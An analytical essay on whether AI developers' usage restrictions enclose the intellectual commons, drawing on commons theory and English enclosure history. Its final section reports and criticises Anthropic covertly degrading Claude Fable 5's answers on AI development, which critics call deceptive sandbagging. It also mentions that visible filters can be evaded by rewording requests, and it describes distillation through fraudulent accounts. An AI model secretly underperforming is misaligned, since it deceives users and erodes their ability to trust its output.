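# Do Frontier AI Developers' Restrictions on Model Use Enclose the Intellectual Commons?

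## How frontier models are made and how their use is restricted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They train the models largely on writing, computer code and research that other people made public. They keep the finished models on their own machines, charge for access, and limit who may use them and for what. Any such limit, whether written into a contract or built into the software, is a usage restriction.

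Critics call this an enclosure of the intellectual commons. The commons here means the knowledge and works that many people may use without an owner's permission, along with the practices that keep them available. Enclosing it means turning something people could use in common into something a private holder can charge for or refuse. Talisman makes this charge against the American laboratories in *When the Commons Disappears*, arguing that they trained their models on Wikipedia, the public medical archive PubMed Central and digitised books, and now keep the results as trade secrets.

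The developers answer that every article and line of code their models were trained on is still available to others. They argue that the model itself is new and was expensive to build, and they see no reason to help a competitor copy it cheaply. They add that a system able to break into computer networks or help someone design a virus should not be released without conditions.

### Training data, weights and the API

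A language model starts as a very large set of numbers that do nothing useful, which the developer's software adjusts using training data. The software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and shifts each number slightly to make a better prediction more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists among the company's data sources web pages that anyone can view for free, which its crawler ClaudeBot collects. In a later stage, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses they preferred.

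The numbers that result from this process are called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, train it further, or remove its safeguards, though they can't look up a particular page in the file as they could in a library. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, with or without licence conditions.

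Most customers of the frontier companies have no access to the weights. They use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to the developer's data centre, where the model runs, and only the answer is sent back. Companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model returned.

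Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can inspect it, refuse it, or switch the service off. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and the related model Claude Mythos 5 after the launch, and later restored it. A customer with their own copy of the weights could have kept using the models during the suspension.

### Withheld weights and training methods

Withholding the weights is the most basic restriction, and the others depend on it, since a developer cannot filter or meter the use of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Developers usually also withhold details of how the model was built and trained. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists what Anthropic left undisclosed about Fable 5: the number of parameters (roughly, of weights), the architecture (how the network is laid out), the training data and the training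 methods. These restrictions affect researchers who want to study why a model behaves as it does, and organisations that want to adapt a model or cannot send their records to an outside company. They also affect people whose work may be in the training data, because they have no list to check.

Companies used to publish much more about their models. In 2017, Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design used in later language models, in an open paper detailed enough for others to rebuild it. Talisman traces what OpenAI disclosed about its models after that. The GPT-2 paper of February 2019 gave parameter counts, the architecture and the dataset. The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 gave the model's size, the computing power used in training and a breakdown of the data. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld all of this, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety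 implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge the next day that he expected open-sourcing AI would soon look "just not wise".

OpenAI continued to withhold technical details of its later models. According to Talisman, the document OpenAI issued with its o1 model in December 2024 contained nothing on architecture, and OpenAI forbade users to probe the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without such a document. The document for GPT-5, issued in August 2025, described a router that directs requests to different models, but did not disclose the parameter count, computing budget or training data.

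Talisman is an advocate, and this timeline mostly follows a single company, but what Anthropic left out about Fable 5 fits it. These recent documents are system cards, which report how a model performed in tests of its safety and abilities, and they can be long. Anthropic's card for the Fable 5 release covers deception, cooperation with misuse and much else that no one thought to measure in 2017. Outsiders therefore now learn a lot about how a model behaves but very little about how to build one. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and Sutskever told The Verge in the same interview that competition then weighed more. That matters because the two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy.

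The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the very permissive MIT licence and published a peer-reviewed account of the model in *Nature* that September.

### No-competition clauses and bans on training with outputs

No-competition clauses and bans on training with outputs often appear in the same sentence of a contract, but they cover different conduct. A no-competition clause forbids customers to use a model to develop competing models or products. Whether it applies depends on the customer's purpose, and it can apply even if the model only helped write the rival's code. A ban on training with outputs forbids customers to use the model's answers as training data for another model. Developers mostly aim it at distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

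Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, dates that contract to 17 June 2025 in *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, bar individuals from using its services to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", including training "any" AI or machine learning model.

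OpenAI has a narrower rule for individuals. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, bar them from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The clause covers models, not products in general, and applies only where the customer uses the output. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement with businesses contains the same ban "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI revised its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November 2026 and added nothing about training on outputs.

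Google has two rules on using its AI services to develop other models, one broader than the other. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026), effective 23 March 2026, prohibit developers who build on Gemini from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Google's general terms (Google, 2026), effective 30 July 2026, forbid using AI-generated content from its services "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology". The general ban does not mention competition, so on its face it covers a botanist who trains a small leaf-identification model on Gemini's answers. However, service-specific terms override the general terms where the two conflict, so API customers may face only the narrower ban.

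By contrast, DeepSeek (2025) lists "training other models (such as model distillation)" among the things customers may do with outputs in the terms for its developer platform, last updated on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek also claims ownership of its models' parameters and code in the same document, so the difference is not simply between open and closed companies, or between China and the United States. The terms of Elon Musk's company xAI, as ConductAtlas recorded them in *xAI Terms of Service* (2026), prohibit using the service or its output to develop competing "models or services".

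The table shows how the clauses apply to three things a customer might want to do. "Not covered" means only that the clause does not apply; another term might.

| Terms | Train a rival chatbot on the outputs | Train a spam filter on the outputs | Build a rival product without training on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered, unless the product is a model developed with the output |
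| Anthropic, businesses | Forbidden | Allowed, by Anthropic's guidance | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, individuals | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Google, Gemini API | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden if the product is a model |
| Google, general terms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered, unless AI-generated content goes into AI technology |
| DeepSeek, developer platform | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

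Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to use Claude's outputs to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The safety reason it gives is that a model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it. The commercial reason is that a customer who trains a competitor this way is using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment against it.

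The guidance is hard to apply, however. Its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what a customer does when training a small summariser on Claude's summaries. Anthropic also describes such restrictions as standard across the industry. Its large American rivals do impose them, but DeepSeek does not.

OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in the output to the user, and Google disclaims ownership. The limit on training is therefore a condition the customer accepted, not a property right in the text. It affects AI start-ups, university groups that want to build and share a model cheaply, and companies whose product is close to something the developer sells. Companies in the last group can't be sure what the limit covers, because OpenAI and Anthropic leave "compete" undefined in these clauses and sell general-purpose assistants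 that overlap with many other products.

### Subject filters with refusal or fallback

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that flags requests on restricted subjects. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When one of them flagged a request, the system fell back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the answer and notified the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a setting could replace this fallback with a plain refusal, and Anthropic also filtered requests about building cutting-edge AI.

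Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were broad. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company diverted most requests on biology and chemistry, because it no longer trusted the narrow filter to stop well-resourced attackers and because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, Anthropic's strongest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is used to carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

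Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any fallback, on average. That average includes people who never ask about the filtered subjects, so it offers little reassurance to those who do. The burden falls on biologists, chemists, security engineers and their students, who ordinarily work in these subjects.

### Trusted access tiers

Some people can get the filters lifted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. At launch, Anthropic offered it, in collaboration with the US government, to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a second programme to give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters in place. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general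 use* that OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

Under a trusted access programme, the answer depends as much on who is asking as on the request. Two people can type the same question and get answers of different quality because only one of them belongs to an approved organisation. Independent researchers and small institutions are the most likely to be excluded.

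### Exclusion by country or ownership

Google lets developers use the Gemini API, or offer products built on it, only "within an available region". Anthropic makes its list of supported countries and regions part of the contract. OpenAI excludes countries under a US embargo and any person or entity that trade law restricts dealings with, so someone can be excluded even outside an embargoed country. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would also refuse companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

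These rules deny access to a student in an unsupported country, whatever she wants to ask, and to the Singapore office of a Chinese company. Developers choose some of these restrictions themselves and impose others to comply with the law. DeepSeek gives users wide latitude on outputs, but it also requires customers to obey export controls and sanctions, and it does not promise that its service will be available everywhere.

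### Restrictions by contract and restrictions inside the product

No-competition clauses and bans on training with outputs are promises that customers make by accepting the terms. The developer must then discover any breach and act on it. Anthropic may suspend a business customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and most disputes go to arbitration. Developers can discover breaches late. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of breaking its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

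Withheld weights, subject filters and access tiers work inside the product, so they do not depend on anyone keeping a promise. A filter acts before the answer arrives and applies to every customer. A no-competition clause depends on the customer's purpose, so two programmers may send Claude identical requests and only the one building a rival breaks the terms. A filter relies almost entirely on the text of a request, so it may not distinguish a hospital laboratory from a would-be poisoner who words a question the same way.

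Developers often use both contracts and technical measures to restrict the same conduct. Anthropic contractually forbids training a competitor, and it also had Fable 5's classifiers divert requests that looked like distillation. Developers also restrict use by country in their contracts and can check accounts to enforce those rules; Anthropic's business customers must cooperate when it asks to verify their identity. Contracts also protect the technical barriers. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to bypass protective measures or reverse engineer the models, and Google specifically forbids extracting weights. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It has committed not to train new models on that data.

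The two methods also differ in how much warning customers get. Anthropic gives businesses 30 days' notice of most changes to its commercial terms, OpenAI gives individuals at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and both publish their terms. But a developer can adjust a classifier without amending the contract, and a customer may learn what it blocks only when it blocks a harmless request.

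## What an intellectual commons is and what counts as enclosing it

People use the word "commons" for a village pasture, the open sea, Wikipedia and Shakespeare's plays. These differ in whether they have rules about who may use them and whether they can run out. Whether a company has enclosed a commons therefore depends partly on which of these the commons resembles.

### Rivalry and excludability

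Economists sort resources by two properties. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people out at reasonable cost. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives examples of each combination. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on commons.

| | Hard to keep people out | Easy to keep people out |
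|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Public goods: sunsets, common knowledge | Club goods: country clubs, day-care centres |

A theorem, like a sunset, is a non-rival good. In a chapter of a later book that Hess and Ostrom edited, Peter Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". The discoverer of an idea can keep it secret at first, but once it is out, it is hard to stop people from using it.

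Hess and Ostrom also separate ideas from the artifacts that carry them, such as books and databases, and from the facilities that store those artifacts, such as libraries and archives. Copyright covers a book's wording but leaves its ideas free for anyone to use. But a company that closes an archive may take away people's only practical way to learn the ideas in it, so people can lose access to a non-rival good even though no one has used it up.

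Under this scheme, a frontier model behind an API is most like the country club. The developer can easily turn anyone away, and one customer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others unless the data centre runs short of chips.

### Open access and governed commons

The best-known argument about commons is that their users ruin them. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture "open to all". A herdsman who adds a cow gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. Hardin saw only two remedies, government control and private ownership.

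Hess and Ostrom object to the phrase "open to all". Under open access, nobody has a legal right to keep anyone else out. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource and may exclude outsiders. Hardin described open access but called it a commons, the name for common property. His prediction of ruin holds for some open-access resources, and Hess and Ostrom cite the collapse of the California sardine fishery. But most village pastures had members and rules. In his later Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin narrowed the claim to an "unmanaged commons".

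Ostrom and others spent decades studying commons that people managed. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports that isolated, anonymous participants in laboratory experiments overharvest a shared resource, and that letting them talk to each other reduces the overharvesting. Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems found governed commons, meaning resources whose users set strict boundaries, allotted shares, monitored one another and punished rule-breakers with graduated penalties.

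The public domain consists of works that copyright never covered or no longer covers, and anyone may use them. Hess and Ostrom class it as open access by deliberate policy. Hardin's argument doesn't apply to it, because reading *Hamlet* doesn't leave less of it for others.

Much of the intellectual commons is governed. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026) points out that open-source software projects, Wikipedia and scientific journals all have some process for accepting or rejecting contributions. Anyone can read the result without using it up, but editors and reviewers have limited time, so their attention is a rival good that outsiders can exhaust. A definition of the intellectual commons therefore has to include the practices that keep works available as well as the works themselves.

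A commons can also have an owner. Williams explains that a local lord owned the English common land and the villagers held rights to use it, although he borrows a definition of commons as things "that no one owns and are shared by everyone". Hess and Ostrom divide property into separate rights, including the rights to enter, take something away, manage the resource, exclude others and sell. A villager could hold the right to take firewood without the right to sell it. So someone can lose a commons by losing a single right, even if the land keeps the same owner.

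### What English enclosure did

In 1750, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, the land in more than a third of English parishes was still not private property in the modern sense. Farmers owned narrow strips scattered across large open fields. Villagers also had rights to use the land that varied by season and place. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) lists grazing animals on the fields after harvest, cutting turf for fuel, gathering bracken and gorse, and digging stone, clay and sand. Enclosure ended these rights and combined the strips into compact private farms, usually behind new hedges, fences or walls.

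At first, landowners could enclose a whole parish only if all of them agreed. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* describes how, from about 1700, Parliament let the owners of three-quarters of the land by value petition for enclosure even if others objected. That share was a convention, and Parliament set no official threshold until 1836. The document recording consent listed only landowners, so it left out villagers who used the common but owned no land.

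Commissioners then heard claims and redrew the map. They compensated only some rights with land, and rights based on custom were harder to prove than those based on a deed. Those who received land had to help pay for the surveying, roads and fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate of at least £12 an acre, almost five years' income for a farmer with 20 acres. Many could not raise the money and may have had to sell. In Barton-upon-Humber, where enclosure began in 1797, three families owned 63% of the parish by the time it ended.

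Scholars still dispute whether enclosure improved farming. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, used records of 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young visited around 1770. After rent, taxes and other costs, farmers kept about £1.22 an acre on open-field farms and £0.24 on enclosed ones. Allen found no gain in efficiency from enclosing open arable fields. He concluded that rents rose after enclosure mainly because landowners replaced old, cheap leases with new ones, which moved income from farmers to landowners.

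Heldring and colleagues found much larger gains. Open and enclosed parishes are hard to compare because parishes chose whether to enclose, and those with the least to gain often didn't. The researchers therefore used differences in how often Parliament passed the petitions of nearby parishes with similar political representation, which had little to do with the quality of a given parish's soil. They estimated that parliamentary enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes where it was a realistic option. The estimated average effect across all parishes was 75 to 78% smaller, or roughly 10 to 11%, because many had already enclosed part of their land by private agreement.

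The later study by Heldring and colleagues deals with a problem that Allen's comparison could not, so enclosure probably raised output, though in the average parish the gain was far below the headline figure. Heldring and colleagues also found that enclosure made landholding much more unequal. Allen agrees with them that landowners benefited, and neither he nor they dispute that common rights disappeared. The people who lost their grazing may still have had a fair complaint even if harvests grew.

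The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "class robbery", and Williams agrees. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now find little corruption in the process and reject the word "robbery", while allowing that a legal enclosure could still be inequitable. The disagreement is partly about whether enclosure that followed the law can be called robbery when landowners made that law.

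### Boyle's second enclosure movement

The legal scholar James Boyle (2003), in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, extended the idea of enclosure from land to intellectual property. During the twentieth century, copyright, patents and related rights spread to many things that people had been free to use. Hess and Ostrom, writing for the same conference, described information that had once been free as increasingly "privatized, monitored, encrypted, and restricted". Their examples included publishers who license journals to libraries and can later withdraw them. When a licence ends, a library may lose even the back issues, which it would have kept if it had bought the journal. Developers similarly sell access to a model without handing over a copy, but libraries had owned their journals before, whereas nobody outside the companies had owned the models.

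The comparison with land is weaker in one respect. A landowner could argue that a fence would prevent overgrazing, but that argument doesn't apply to a poem, because reading it doesn't use it up. The usual defence of intellectual property is that exclusive rights encourage people to write and invent things that would not otherwise exist. That defence works much better for new works than for old ones. If a legislature put a book back under copyright a century after its author died, it would take away a freedom readers already had and could not encourage the author to write anything.

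Williams isn't sure that intellectual property law did anything comparable to enclosure, which destroyed the commoners' way of life. The law may have helped some writers and artists earn a living. Programmers have also used it to protect a commons. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use, alter and share a program, on condition that derivative works carry the same licence. Copyright owners use this condition to stop other people from closing off what the owners have shared.

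### A strict test and a wider sense

Land enclosure, together with the clearer cases of intellectual property, suggests a strict test for enclosure. None of the writers above sets it out in this form, but it captures what people usually object to when they compare something with the hedges:

1. People could use the resource in common.
2. Someone's act takes that use away.
3. Control of the resource passes to a private holder.
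4. The people who lose the use neither agreed to it nor received compensation.

A cottager who lost her grazing and received no land meets all of these conditions. Her neighbour does not, because he agreed by signing the petition and was better off with the compact farm he received. The same act can therefore be enclosure for some people and a fair exchange for others.

Requiring a private holder excludes some serious losses. Hess and Ostrom describe how governments in Nepal, Thailand and elsewhere nationalised forests that local people had managed. The villagers lost their legal standing and the forests often deteriorated, but no company or landlord gained control. The condition about consent or compensation means that the test identifies a wrong as well as a change of ownership. If every villager agrees to sell the green to a builder and they share the money, nobody has a grievance, though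 a historian may still call the sale enclosure.

The hardest requirement for enclosing a non-rival good is depriving others of its use, because copying a book leaves it available to everyone else. Someone has to make it unavailable by restricting it legally, withdrawing the copies, taking over the library, or driving away its maintainers.

In a wider sense, enclosure means private capture of value from a commons, even if everyone can still use the commons. On this view, the complaint is about who profits from shared work.

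A publisher that compiles an encyclopedia from public-domain books and charges for it doesn't enclose them in the strict sense, because the books are still available and a rival can compile another encyclopedia from them. It does enclose them in the wider sense, because it earns money from work that other people left free. Yet hardly anyone would object, and readers gain a convenient book. The wider sense covers much of ordinary publishing, so anyone who uses it as an accusation has to say what else is wrong. The publisher would also enclose the books in the strict sense if it bought the last surviving copies and locked them in a warehouse, or persuaded a legislature to forbid anyone else to reprint them.

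A tutor who has read the whole public library might charge for lessons and refuse to teach anyone who intends to become a tutor. The library is still open, and her skill was never common property, so her refusal takes away nothing that would-be tutors had and isn't enclosure in the narrower sense. In the wider sense, she was already enclosing when she charged her first pupil, and the refusal makes no difference. People are most likely to resent that she learned freely from others but won't let would-be tutors learn from her, and neither sense identifies this as the problem.

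The case changes if she accepts future tutors as pupils but makes every pupil promise never to teach. A pupil who keeps that promise gives up a freedom he had before he met her, which included teaching from the library's own books. His agreement normally rules out strict enclosure, but it counts for less if she is the only tutor in town.

The tutor also has a justification that an AI developer lacks, because her hours are limited and every lesson she gives to a future rival is one she can't give to someone else. A developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, so it can't cite scarcity as a reason for withholding them. It has to appeal to its investment or to the danger of the model being misused.

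### Williams's case against AI

Williams published his paper in October 2026, mainly for scientists who had never studied the history of the commons. He starts by claiming that scientific literature, open-source software and much of the rest of human culture form a commons. People build it largely outside the market, through what the legal scholar Yochai Benkler called peer production, in which many contributors choose their own tasks and a shared process sorts good work from bad. Williams counts some of the results among humanity's greatest achievements.

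His next premise is that large language models could not exist without this material. He cites Kandpal and Raffel's estimate that the training text would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for its production, and infers that the text accounts for most of the model's value. This inference is questionable because an input's production cost doesn't determine how much of the final value it contributes. For example, a cheap improvement in training can make the same text far more useful.

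He then compares the trillions of dollars developers hope to earn with the amount that returns to the people who wrote the material, which he puts in the low billions, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors. He calls the companies "defectors", a term for those who take the wealth of a commons for private gain. He considers the reply that AI also gives something back, including new mathematical results, and compares developers in this respect to fertiliser companies selling to farmers. He is wary of the comparison because most scholars, like subsistence farmers, do not work for profit, while the sellers want to make fortunes.

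Finally, he argues that AI tools damage peer production by flooding editors, reviewers and software maintainers with poor submissions, and that machines may eventually write research faster than people can read it. He concludes that AI makes it possible to do to the information commons what enclosure did in England, where it both transferred wealth and destroyed a way of life. He leaves open whether a full enclosure movement will follow, because he regards that as a political question.

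Williams concedes the central point against the strict charge of enclosure, which is that developers have built something new and, "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched". His argument about profit therefore needs the wider sense of enclosure. He thinks AI is worse than the encyclopedia mainly because of its scale. A film about Sherlock Holmes draws on a small piece of shared culture, while a language model draws on nearly all of it, and it is impossible to ask everyone whose writing is on the internet for permission. Scale makes the missing payment larger, but it doesn't close a resource that remains open.

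The damage to peer production is a more promising basis for a charge of enclosure in the strict sense. If Wikipedia's editors gave up, readers could lose something they now use in common. But Wikipedia would then be a ruined commons with no new owner, which is closer to Hardin's pasture than to Barton-upon-Humber. Williams would also have to show that people then turned to a company for what Wikipedia used to give them, and that the company's conduct had brought this about.

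He also says almost nothing about restrictions on how customers use AI. He objects to how companies build and profit from it and to what people do with it. If a developer gave away the weights of a model trained on the same material, that would remove much of the private gain he complains of, but the flood of poor submissions would continue and the developer would have less power to stop it.

### Free-riding, exclusion and dependence

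Critics often use "enclosure" for complaints that have better names. One is free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to its upkeep. Hess and Ostrom explain that free-riding leads people to invest too little in maintaining a resource. A developer that trains on Wikipedia and gives nothing back free-rides on its editors, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading Wikipedia. The natural remedy is for the developer to contribute something, which could be money, labour or the release of its model.

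Being excluded from a new good is different from losing the use of an existing one. An opinion post on the internet-industry site CircleID compares opposition to open-source AI with the fencing of common land and calls it an "AI Enclosure Movement". But a company that declines to release a model it has always kept on its own machines takes away nothing that outsiders had. Outsiders may still have a claim to the model, but they would have to show that the developer owes them access, perhaps because it has failed to leave "enough, and as good" for others, as John Locke required of anyone who takes private property from a common stock. If a developer publishes a model under an open licence and later manages to revoke the licence, however, people lose a use they already had.

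People can also come to depend on a private good while everything that used to be free stays free. Suppose every other laboratory in a chemist's field uses a frontier model, and the developer refuses to serve her. She can still read the same journals, but reading them is no longer enough to keep up. This disadvantage may matter more to her than losing a database would, and it gives the developer power over her work, but it takes nothing out of the commons.

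Dependence can become something closer to strict enclosure. If readers moved to paid models and volunteers then stopped maintaining an open reference work, people without a subscription would lose a resource they had used, and a private company would control the replacement. Even then, readers' own choices would have caused much of the loss, so it would matter whether the developer had only offered a better service or had also helped exhaust the volunteers. Only evidence can show how far open resources are actually shrinking.

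### Was there ever a bargain?

Some writers reject the idea of a commons that AI companies have betrayed. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, does so in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, a comment on an article of nearly the same name by Lisa Macpherson and Anna Tumadóttir. He argues that AI could not have broken the open web's bargain because there was none, and he calls the idea of a social contract behind a knowledge commons "pure fiction". Most people who post online are "just talking to each other", he says. He fears that a new bargain would favour institutions and burden ordinary people with legal terms.

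He is right that most people who posted online negotiated nothing, but this doesn't defeat the strict test, because a commons doesn't require a bargain. Many English villagers held rights that rested on long use, and the commissioners had to interview residents to find out what those rights were. Likewise, a body of writing can be a commons because people are in fact free to read and build on it, whatever its authors intended. If a company fenced it off, readers would lose that freedom even if no one had promised it to them.

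It weakens the wider sense more. If all the old forum posts are still online, someone who objects to a developer's profits has to explain why the developer owes the people who wrote them anything. A broken promise would have been the simplest explanation, and without one the critic needs another, such as fairness. Some of the material does come with terms. Programmers who release code under the GPL choose the conditions on which others may build on it, and a critic can ask whether a developer has kept to them. Someone who argued about bicycle brakes on a forum in 2009 probably set no conditions.

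## The dispute over using Claude Fable 5 to build other AI models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sold access to the public but weakened the model's help for people building their own frontier models, without notifying them when it did so. AI researchers protested within hours. The next day Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and promised to make the limit visible, but kept it in place.

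The protesters often mixed complaints that need different answers. Some objected to the deception, which was the only complaint the apology addressed. Others objected to any limit on this kind of work, or to Anthropic's continued use of the same model for its own AI research.

### The hidden limit and its reversal

Anthropic disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM (large language model) development". Anthropic gave as examples pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a new model in the first stage of training, and distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that work over many chips. The passage also covered chip design.

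The biology and cybersecurity filters openly passed requests to Opus 4.8. For requests about AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well and without notifying the user. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the prompt before the model processed it, or by using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

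Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least three in ten of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more traffic than average, which would lower that share.

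Goldman (2026) reported the reversal for Fortune on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), removing the 0.03% estimate from the description of the limit. In the apps, flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 and users got a notice. API users got a refusal with a reason, unless they had opted in to automatic fallback. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether to comply with a US export-control order.

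Fallback to Opus 4.8 gives a researcher a less capable model, though this is less of a setback than a refusal. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Anthropic reported scores of 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, which uses tasks from real open-source projects, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

### The complaint about secrecy

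Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who had recently led work at the institute AI2, published his criticism on the day of the release in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on biology and cybersecurity, even if they annoyed people. But he called a model that became less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", meaning AI that doesn't do what it should for its user.

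He also thought the inconsistency revealed a motive. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders had regarded AI development as a true safety priority, they would not have released the model with such an unclear safeguard in that area. He asked why there was no classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. Anthropic announced one the next day, which met this objection but not his wider complaint that the company was entrenching its lead.

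*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who gets a notice each time the filter triggers can reword the request until the notice stops. The developer then has to make the filter harder to evade, which takes time and catches more harmless requests. With a hidden filter, users get no such notice, so Anthropic could make the filter narrower and release it sooner.

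Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but still called the decision a "very bad move". He objected that a hidden limit affects many more people than those whose requests it alters. He argued that secretly altering 0.03% of requests would do more harm than openly downgrading ten times as many, if people in a tenth or half of all organisations started to wonder whether an odd answer about machine learning was sabotage. This seems right, because a researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend a week looking for the fault in her own experiment.

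The hidden limit also conflicted with what Anthropic had promised about Claude. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Anthropic had trained the model towards this standard, then added a system that steered it away. Mowshowitz pointed out a related tension, since one of the dangers Anthropic assesses in its system card is that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers.

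In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz noted that every AI company makes its models avoid some subjects in ways users can't see. That is true of training, but Forethought gives a reason to treat hidden changes to a running model differently. A company can switch them on and off quickly and apply them to a small group or even one person, and governments could press it to do so. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to alter answers this way without disclosure, and that employees report breaches. It adds that the disclosure should be prominent, whereas Anthropic's was a passage deep in a 319-page document.

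Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, worried about the credibility of AI safety. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and said, in a post that Goldman quoted, that it greatly strengthened the argument that safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The policy gives people a reason to doubt the next company that asks them to accept a restriction for safety reasons, though it doesn't prove Ball's point that safety is hype. After the reversal, according to Mowshowitz, Ball thought that Anthropic should have known better but had quickly corrected its mistake, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

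The reversal had a drawback for the people who had demanded it. Anthropic warned that while it improved the classifiers, the visible filter would flag more harmless requests. As a result, some AI researchers who would have had Fable 5's full help under the hidden system got Opus 4.8 instead.

### Helping less careful developers

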